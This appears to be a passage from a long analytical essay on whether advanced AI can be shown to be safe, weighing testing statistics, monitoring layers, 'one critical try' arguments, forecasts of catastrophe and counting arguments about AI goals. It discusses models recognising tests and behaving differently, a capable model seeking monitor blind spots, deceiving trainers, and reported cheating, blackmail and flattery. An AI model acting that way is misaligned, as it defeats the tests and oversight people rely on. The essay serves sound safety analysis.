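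Computing has since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. They thought this shifted the doubt to questions such as whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the method for spotting failures could be trusted. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, which some readers had taken from the earlier paper. What people can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much they know about similar systems.

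AI developers are in much the same position. They can run millions of prompts through many copies of a model, so the number of trials is often not their main problem. Recognising a failure is harder, for example when a model has written a long program that may contain a subtle security hole. It is harder still to know whether the trials resemble what will happen later.

### When trials stop being representative

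The 3/p rule assumes that trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that even an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Three million harmless answers to questions are good evidence about a model's next answer to a similar question, but much weaker evidence about what it will do with a bank account and a month to work unsupervised.

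Trials also stop being representative if a system behaves differently when people test it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The cars passed, and would have kept passing however many times regulators repeated the same kind of test. No one programs language models to do this, but researchers have recently found that leading models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do.

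Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it completes three million trials without a failure, only the 30,000 it did not recognise are evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test. Those 30,000 rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, but they are too few to rule out a rate above one in a million. If the model recognises every test, none of the three million trials provides such evidence. A tester who cannot tell which tests the model recognised does not know how many of the trials provide it.

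Developers reward good behaviour in situations they set up, so a model could learn to behave well only in situations of that sort, even if it is not plotting anything.

### Relying on the system less

Engineers can get round some of these limits by designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants made up the difference with separate safety mechanisms. If two mechanisms each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million. Testing each mechanism to the 1-in-10,000 level takes only about 30,000 trials.

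AI developers can similarly limit what a model can access, require a person to approve its important actions, and have a second model monitor it. This weakens the first premise of the assurance argument, because people might be able to assure the whole arrangement even if they cannot assure the model inside it.

The weak point is the assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, all written for the experiment, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

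An AI monitor trained on similar data and by similar methods to the model it watches may well miss the same things as that model. A capable model trying to get past a monitor could also look for cases the monitor handles badly, which a faulty reactor valve cannot do. Layers of protection make a catastrophe less likely, but no one can use them to assure safety without good evidence about how they fail together.

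### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine is the standard example used to show that people can trust something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) discusses these examples as an objection raised by the ethicist Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that opacity alone is no reason to keep AI out of medicine.

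Explanations can even lead people to do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that taking more would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory, so in that case testing was a better guide than a plausible account of the mechanism.

Chan replies that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient and the clinical trials support the choice, but a doctor who follows an opaque program may not know which facts about the patient led to its recommendation, and so cannot explain it. This is a good point about how doctors should treat patients, but it has less to do with safety, because a patient could reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works to a well-explained one that does not.

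A better reply, for safety purposes, is that researchers can apply the results of a controlled drug trial to later patients because conditions stay much the same. In the trial, they assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so differences in the results are probably due to the drug. Later patients have similar bodies and take tablets containing the same chemical, and lithium works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

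If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one in a thousand. Rarer side effects may appear only once many more people take the drug. Societies accept this risk because each failure harms one patient and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. After a catastrophe caused by AI, nobody would be able to withdraw the product and try again.

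Medicine shows that people can sometimes assure the safety of something they do not understand. Testing is enough when conditions stay similar to those tested and people can survive the mistakes that remain. Defenders of the assurance argument expect neither to be true of the AI systems that concern them.

Even within medicine, arguments for using opaque AI usually set limits on its use. Chan would let doctors use it when they can confirm its suggestion independently, or when a patient is so ill that there is little to lose. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a doctor checks a program's suggestion, much of the assurance comes from the doctor's own knowledge. Checking becomes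 harder as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them.

### Minds that nobody can read

People also trust each other without being able to explain what happens in anyone's brain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use this point against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

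Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its goals, since its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that anybody's friendliness could hide other goals. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

The usual answer is that people know a lot about other people. A passenger who knows nothing about the pilot's neurons still knows that nearly all humans want to stay alive and that the pilot is on the plane. Applying that knowledge to AI raises the reference class problem again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new product may differ from familiar ones in some important way that nobody has seen before.

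Barnett and colleagues think that language models do resemble people in the relevant ways. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitism, as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues point out that these are all familiar human faults, which does count against calling the behaviour alien. But training on human writing rewards models for producing what a human would produce, so they would sound human whether or not their words had similar causes to ours. Researchers would need to understand the models better to find out whether the causes are similar.

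Soares goes too far in the other direction when he argues that AI's helpful behaviour today is no evidence about whether it cares about the right things. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compares the theory that developers are succeeding in making AI care about the right things with the theory that AI cares about strange things which happen to coincide with the right ones during training. He reasons that both theories predict the helpful behaviour, so it can't favour either. But evidence favours whichever theory made it more probable. Someone who expected training to work had more reason to predict today's mostly cooperative chatbots than someone who expected strange goals, so the chatbots' good behaviour should be at least slightly reassuring, though it is far from enough to assure safety.

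Societies deal with the opacity of human minds by limiting what any one person can do, through audits, courts and elections. Most people will eat a coworker's cookies, but few would give that coworker sole control of a nuclear arsenal. So even if AI were very humanlike, the comparison with people would support using AI systems with limited powers much more than building ones that nobody could stop.

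### One critical try or many corrections

Developers have corrected many faults in AI systems after release. Whether they can keep doing so depends on a claim by Yudkowsky and Soares about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

They divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. During the first period, people can test their ideas about alignment and learn from the ones that fail. Those ideas have to work by the start of the second, because an AI that tried to kill everyone would then succeed. Yudkowsky made the same point in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that failure on "the first really dangerous try is fatal".

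Developers can run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems. But they cannot try again in the situation that matters most, and success on the weaker systems has to carry over to it.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Many systems lie between an AI with no power and one that could easily take over the world, and these could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Barnett and colleagues compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off, but which could not conquer the world either. They argue that developers will be able to see and correct what goes wrong as AI passes through these stages. Their example is OpenAI, which made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems it found, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

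*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* also doubts that there is a single point beyond which everything is lost. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dwell on accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the idea that slow progress would help. They imagine people trying to enslave dragons, which might grow up quickly or slowly but would roast their masters once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They are right that the story is not evidence, but it describes a kind of fault that correction in stages would miss because it appears only when it is too late.

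A simple calculation shows how much depends on such faults. Suppose a dangerous fault exists, and AI passes through ten stages before it could overpower people. If developers have an even chance of finding and fixing the fault at each stage, the chance that it survives all ten is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault is of the hidden kind. The chance that it survives becomes

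0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

or about 10 per cent. Adding another ninety stages would hardly lower it. The number of stages therefore matters much less than whether dangerous faults would show up in any of them.

Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for caution. Common faults show up first, so the ones that remain tend to be rare. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, from a military-style command and control system, running the system almost twelve times as long made the average time between failures less than four times longer. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose testers had removed six bugs. They estimated that it would meet the standard for aircraft after testers removed 23, but that finding the last of those would take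 about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Soares gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In his account, Musk thought Grok was too "woke" and tried to have it retrained a little. Grok then began calling itself MechaHitler.

Barnett and colleagues cite cars and aircraft as technologies that people made safer by correcting their faults. But engineers did this partly by finding out why accidents happened. After several Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, repeatedly pressurised it, and found that the metal had cracked from fatigue. Later designers could then guard against fatigue. AI developers can often train away a bad behaviour without learning its cause, and then they do not know whether the cause remains.

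There are also reasons to expect dangerous faults to become apparent early. Weaker systems are likely to be worse at hiding things. In the online discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one commenter suggests that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more capable AIs to arrive later. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning. The commenter adds that an AI almost certain to succeed would still be in a significantly new situation, so the warning might not teach people all they needed to know.

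Barnett and colleagues have shown that developers can learn a lot before the most dangerous stage, and "one try" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. But their work doesn't establish that those lessons will still apply at that stage. A mechanistic understanding would help settle whether they will, because researchers could look for a hidden fault directly, without waiting for a model to act on it.

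### What the argument leaves open

A system may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Three hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 200, but the true rate could be zero.

*Design for Validation* reports that British regulators certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls, even though their head of avionics admitted they could not fully verify its software. The A320 became one of the most widely used airliners in the world, with a good safety record, so the regulators had lacked assurance about a system that turned out to be quite safe. That does not prove they were right to certify it, since passengers bore the risk while the evidence accumulated.

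People can likewise think well of present AI systems and still believe that nobody can assure the safety of future ones. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

One could add the premise that nobody should build a system that might kill everyone unless they have assurance that it won't. Together with the assurance argument, this would be a reason not to build such systems yet. The premise concerns who should bear the burden of proof, and someone could hold it while thinking that a catastrophe was unlikely.

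Concluding that a catastrophe is probable requires a different premise, that most of the systems that, as far as anyone can tell, training could produce would cause a catastrophe once they were powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make such a claim when they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. Whether most possible AI goals are dangerous depends on what training tends to produce, and is a separate question from whether anyone can assure safety.

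## Why opacity may weaken confident predictions of catastrophe

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and, in the same sentence, that they will almost certainly not match ours. Critics see a tension between these claims, because if nobody can tell what a future AI will want, it is hard to see how anybody can be sure that it will want something fatal.

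Stories of catastrophe usually describe the AI in detail. Training gives it a goal its developers did not intend, and it pursues that goal consistently over months and across different tasks. It realises that people would stop it if they knew, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Anyone who tells this story is making claims about the goals, coherence and strategy of a system that does not exist, even though nobody can fully explain existing systems. Critics conclude that the story deserves little confidence.

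Opacity is a bigger problem for claims about an AI's goals than for claims about its strategy. In the comments at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one reader notes that a person can confidently predict losing to Deep Blue without knowing what moves it will play. People could likewise expect to lose a conflict with a far more capable AI without knowing how it would win. But the chess prediction relies on knowing that Deep Blue plays to win, which its engineers built it to do. Nobody knows what a future AI will try to do, or whether it will pursue any one goal for long.

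Yudkowsky and Soares are not contradicting themselves, though. A person can be nearly sure that a lottery ticket will lose without being able to predict the winning number. That confidence comes from knowing how many tickets there are and how the draw works. To justify their own confidence, Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable knowledge of how training selects an AI's goals.

### Radical agnosticism

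In a blog essay, Cowen (2023) argues that the printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also brought the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw this, he says, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its effects either. He expects AI to be similarly disruptive and thinks that no one, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can foresee the results. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is only a distant possibility.

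Cowen also suggests that thoughtful people become alarmed because destruction is easier to describe than how all the parts of a working society will fit together. The longer they reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not there is any danger. This is a good reason to discount long speculative arguments for doom, although it is unclear by how much. But destruction is easy to imagine partly because it really is easier than creation, as Cowen acknowledges, and that is a reason for worry as well as a source of bias.

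The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not convince anyone that there was no need to worry. Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent, so he thinks people will probably survive, but he objects to Cowen's reasoning. He considers several versions of it and says he has trouble finding a strong one.

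Cowen might mean that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so the estimated risk should stay very low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. Alexander answers that there is no record of alien starships, or of AI above human level, from which to take a base rate. Someone could cite a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, but someone else could cite the dozen or so times that a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, which then replaced it. The second comparison is loose because those ancestors didn't set out to create their successors, but the comparison with inventions is loose too, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer it.

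Or he might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it gets 1 per cent. Alexander suggests, for example, that the aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus. Anyone who thought of another hundred outcomes would halve the estimated probability of extinction without learning anything about the ship.

Cowen might instead think that people should assume a danger doesn't exist until someone proves it does. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the doctors mistook the lack of research for evidence that the virus didn't spread this way.

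Alexander's answers refute any argument that infers safety from ignorance alone. But he makes a similar mistake when he writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, a person who knew nothing about the starship would have to give 50 per cent each to the aliens killing everyone, coming only to trade, and all being dead, although at most one of these can be true.

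### Whether standing still is an option

Cowen makes another argument that Alexander does not quote. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He replies that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI. Most living Americans have known only a world in which their country was dominant and technology did not change radically. He thinks that technological calm is ending and that American dominance may end too, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. People can still choose whether to get something in return for the upheaval. AI offers cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

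Alexander does not answer this argument. His starship example shows that ignorance does not make a thing safe, but Cowen's conclusion requires only that going ahead be better than the alternatives. Alexander's closest reply is a joke that American society is excellent at strangling innovation and has at last found a problem that calls for it. As a reply, it works only if slowing AI down is possible and would help, which Cowen denies.

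Cowen's argument also has a gap. If the old stability is ending, every option carries some risk, but some may be riskier than others. Suppose the chance of a permanent disaster is 8 per cent if developers go as fast as they can and 3 per cent if they go slowly. Development continues in both cases, but going slowly is much safer. Someone who still recommended speed would have to show that it brings enough extra benefit to justify the added risk, or dispute the figures.

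Either way they would be comparing long-term futures, which radical agnostics say nobody can do. Cowen does so anyway when he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, rules out international cooperation, and fears that waiting would lead to a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He could say that these are broad judgements, not specific scenarios. But then people who worry about AI can make broad judgements too, such as that it is dangerous to build something more capable than oneself without knowing how it works.

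Cowen supports some precautions, including work on alignment, some of which he has funded through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. His *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), a summary of a later interview, reports his complaint that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. These views are compatible with putting the risk at 10 per cent.

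### Many routes and long chains

Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, catastrophe may be likely. Suppose there are twenty separate ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance of happening, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^20 ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent. A critic could go through all twenty, correctly dismiss each as improbable, and end up with a completely wrong idea of the total.

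A chain of required steps has the opposite effect. One of the readers at AI Snake Oil thinks that an AI takeover needs five things to happen, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers achieve human-level general AI | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy | 65% |
| Alignment fails for very powerful agents | 20% |
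| The misaligned AIs are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-aligned AI is able to stop them | 15% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives about 0.9 per cent, even though three of the steps are each at least 50 per cent likely. Another reader replies that any particular disaster looks improbable when someone lists its requirements, but that there are many kinds of disaster and many companies building many AIs.

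Both readers have a point, and the result depends on whether the routes share a step. Suppose all twenty routes require developers to fail to align the AI, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that each route then has a 30 per cent chance. Each route is still 3 per cent likely overall, but the total chance of catastrophe falls from 46 per cent to about 10 per cent, because no route is open in the 90 per cent of cases where alignment succeeds. The case for a low probability of catastrophe is therefore stronger if every route requires the same step and that step probably will not happen. Alignment failure would not be such a step if, for example, people could also lose control by gradually transferring power to AI systems that did what their owners asked.

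Chains are easy to get wrong when one unknown affects several of the steps. Imagine someone who does not know whether advanced AI is a technology that goes wrong easily, and thinks the chances are even. If it does go wrong easily, each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance. If it does not, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken separately, every step looks 50 per cent likely, and multiplying five halves gives about 3 per cent. The correct figure is

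0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.295

or about 30 per cent. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably the kind of technology that goes wrong easily, so the second step is 82 per cent likely and not 50.

The reader's last step may have this problem. By that point in the chain, developers have already failed to align some very powerful agents, yet the reader gives an 85 per cent chance that a well-aligned AI will be there to stop them. If the cause of that failure also affects the AIs that are supposed to help, the chance that nothing stops the takeover might be 60 per cent rather than 15, which would raise the total from 0.9 to 3.7 per cent. Bates also reasons from conditional probabilities, and thinks the true risk is probably below 3 per cent. Any such estimate depends on how strongly the steps are correlated.

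Opacity makes that especially hard to judge, because ignorance of how training shapes a model affects many steps at once. Opacity gives no general reason to prefer the chain to the list of routes.

### Two ways of stating a belief

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things when they state a probability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, came to think that this difference had made their debate much less productive. Ngo (2023) distinguishes two conventions in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under inside view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws or gaps that they cannot identify. Under Knightian norms, they make that adjustment before reporting.

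Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper hosted by Harvard Law School, says such uncertainty exists when people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, and suggests that AI may be such a case. If it is, then on a strict reading people cannot call catastrophe either probable or improbable. Ngo uses the term more loosely. He thinks people can estimate how much to distrust a model from the quality of the evidence for it, including how many successful predictions they have made with it.

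He imagines someone announcing a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. The listener assumes that this figure already allows for unknown errors, thinks nobody could know so much about the future, and stops listening to the reasons. If the speaker had said "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", the listener could have discussed those paths. The same reasoning might lead to a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on how much the listener distrusts models of the future.

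Ngo would ideally have people divide their belief in a claim between true, false and what they cannot model, but he says they often count the last part against whichever claim they think has the burden of proof. Suppose someone gives 45 per cent to catastrophe, 5 per cent to survival and 50 per cent to futures they cannot model. If they think the burden is on the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, they report a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they think it is on the claim that people will survive, they report a 5 per cent chance of survival, and so a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, which shows why Ngo calls the practice unprincipled.

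One commenter doubts that better communication would have settled the dispute with Cowen. In this commenter's view, Cowen thinks civilisation has done well by being optimistic about the unknown and should carry on, while Yudkowsky thinks AI is too different from other technologies for that optimism. If so, they disagree about how to reason, and expressing their probabilities differently would only make the disagreement clearer.

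### How certain a pessimist can be

By the model-error formula, doubt about an argument for catastrophe limits how confidently anyone can predict catastrophe. A pessimist who allows a 20 per cent chance that their argument is wrong, and an even chance of survival if it is, must put the chance of survival at 10 per cent or more, so they can put the chance of catastrophe no higher than 90 per cent. To reach 99 per cent with the same even chance, they would have to be at least 98 per cent sure that their argument was right, which is a lot of confidence to have in a theory about the internal workings of machines that nobody has built.

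This objection is strong against near certainty but much weaker against an estimate of 20 or 30 per cent. Critics who argue that the risk is low also need grounds for a low default estimate, and opacity does not provide them. A commenter on Ngo's post finds it hard to predict when and how advanced AI will arrive, and is more pessimistic as a result, arguing that a system people cannot predict will be harder to align.

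### Probabilities as a basis for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against governments using estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, though they take no position on the true probability. They say that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones and use physics to roughly estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI forecasters have no comparable record or theory, so they have to rely on judgement.

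AI experts and forecasters differ a great deal in their judgements of the risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a specialist in forecasting, put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for being persuasive.

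Forecasters' track records cannot settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second can overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but such cases are rare and barely affect her score under the usual scoring systems. To be 95 per cent sure of telling the two apart, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A good record on elections and wars is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone exaggerates tiny risks.

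That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a law on a forecast of 1 per cent, but it does not show that the true figure is lower. It also undermines confidence in forecasts of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their figures.

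Several readers of AI Snake Oil thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had not applied their doubts consistently. The two end their essay by claiming that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how anyone can be confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader added that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

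Another reader argues, against both sides, that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that a single probability of doom is not enough to work this out. The natural starting point for asteroids is the chance of an impact if people do nothing, but AI has no equivalent because developers already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero when people learn more. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A 10 per cent forecast of nuclear war is different in their view, because it mostly reflects events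 that haven't happened yet, which more research now would not settle.

The distinction is a good argument for the research they want governments to fund, but it gives little reason to relax in the meantime. The astronomers were right to take a 2 per cent chance seriously while they were still uncertain. They could also resolve their uncertainty years before any impact, whereas nobody knows whether researchers will understand advanced AI before companies build it.

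Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot foresee. This includes early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. People can see the value of these measures without knowing the probability of extinction. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

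Some of their other proposals depend more on their own view of AI. They want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Yet they also cautiously recommend encouraging companies to release models openly, while accepting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect, but nobody can collect all the copies of a model's weights once a company has published them.

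In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They still prefer resilience, and argue that restrictions on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions on harms that have already occurred. They accept some precautions, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders more time to prepare. But they expect rivals and open models to catch up with the leading systems within months, so they think limiting access can provide only a little extra time.

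That essay is mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defenders at least know roughly what they are defending. Two-person approval for bank transfers and better screening of DNA orders would also hinder a misaligned AI. There is also no way yet to estimate how well such defences would hold against a system more capable than the people who designed them.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

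Ngo suggested that people should trust a model more if it has produced successful predictions. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have none. They ask that a theory about the effects of present training methods make testable predictions about present systems. They call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

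Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares fit whatever happens into their theory afterwards, treating a chatbot's bad behavior as a sign of alien drives and its good behavior as the result of training it to seem friendly. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations unlike anything in training. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that people had rarely, if ever, caught a model plotting to kill everyone, which is the behavior they think the theory most naturally predicts.

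Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their theory does not predict hostile behaviour from today's models, because an AI too weak to win would have no reason to start a fight, and a model without long-term plans would have nothing to plot. That is a fair reply. But if their theory gives a 95 per cent chance that today's models would seem mostly friendly, and the rival theory that training works gives 99 per cent, then seeing friendly models hardly changes the odds between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares do not have to give up their theory, but they cannot count this friendliness as support for it, so their confidence needs another basis.

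Support for a confident prediction of catastrophe could come from reasoning. In the online discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one commenter argues that logical arguments are evidence too. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a sufficiently capable AI could presumably think of it too, even if no current model can carry it out. This is a good reason to take deception seriously before it happens, but it is little evidence of how probable deception is, because a capable AI might not want to do many of the things it could do. The commenter also complains that when researchers get a model to misbehave in an experiment, people dismiss the result as artificial. Sceptics who do that are protecting their own view from evidence in much the same way.

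People on both sides could make their views easier to test by saying in advance what would change their minds. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that people who give a high probability of doom should name the circumstances in which their model would break down. A pessimist could agree to lower their estimate if successive generations of models kept the goals developers tried to give them, even after gaining new capabilities and when they had no sign of being watched. An optimist could agree to raise theirs if more capable models drifted further from those goals.

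Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like the way a person learns, because gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, while evolution can only change the genes. They say that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably come to think so too. Yet medieval Florence became famous for its bankers, even though its people grew up with the Church's teaching against lending at interest. Barnett and colleagues may still be right about AI, but their theory is also about how training shapes the inside of a system that nobody can fully explain, so opacity should lower confidence in it too.

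## Whether most possible AI goals are dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if nobody can predict an AI's goals, those goals would almost certainly be fatal to humans. Their reasons, given in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are that safe goals are a tiny share of the goals an AI could have and that nobody knows how to steer training towards them.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they class the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call. They give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They think people can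 likewise know that smarter-than-human AI is lethal without knowing when it will come.

The usual illustration is the chess player who can expect to lose to Deep Blue without foreseeing its moves. Such a player can even work out roughly how badly. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their past results, a player rated D points below an opponent should expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If the gap is 800 points, the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games.

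Both predictions rely on knowledge that holds regardless of the details. Szilard knew from physics that a reaction would grow if each split atom caused more than one other to split, on average. Elo ratings summarise many past games between players who were trying to win. To predict that an AI would try to defeat humans at all, Yudkowsky and Soares need a comparable fact about AI goals that holds however training goes. For this, they rely on the claim that few possible goals are safe.

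### How a counting argument works

A counting argument concludes that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general pattern, which for AI goals runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI's goals will fall somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals is compatible with human survival.
3. Nobody has a good reason to think that training strongly favours the goals in that share.
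4. So a superintelligent AI's goals will almost certainly be incompatible with human survival.

The conclusion is only as good as the third step. Let s be the share of possible goals that are safe. Let k be the number of times more likely training is, on average, to produce a given safe goal than a given dangerous one. The probability that training produces a safe goal is then

P(safe) = sk/(sk + 1 − s)

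Suppose one goal in a million is safe, and training is k times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given dangerous one. If training has no preference, k is 1 and the chance of a safe AI is one in a million. If k is a million, the chance is about 50 per cent, and if k is a hundred million, it is about 99 per cent. Setting k to 1 because nobody knows its value applies the principle of indifference, and the answer then depends on how one divides up the goals.

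In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI goals to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any would work, and conclude that nature could never have found the ones that do. Their count may be right, but evolution does not draw proteins at random, because natural selection keeps what works and builds on it. The comparison shows that a process nobody directs can find something very rare. But natural selection acts on whether a protein works, whereas training acts on an AI's behaviour and affects its goals only indirectly.

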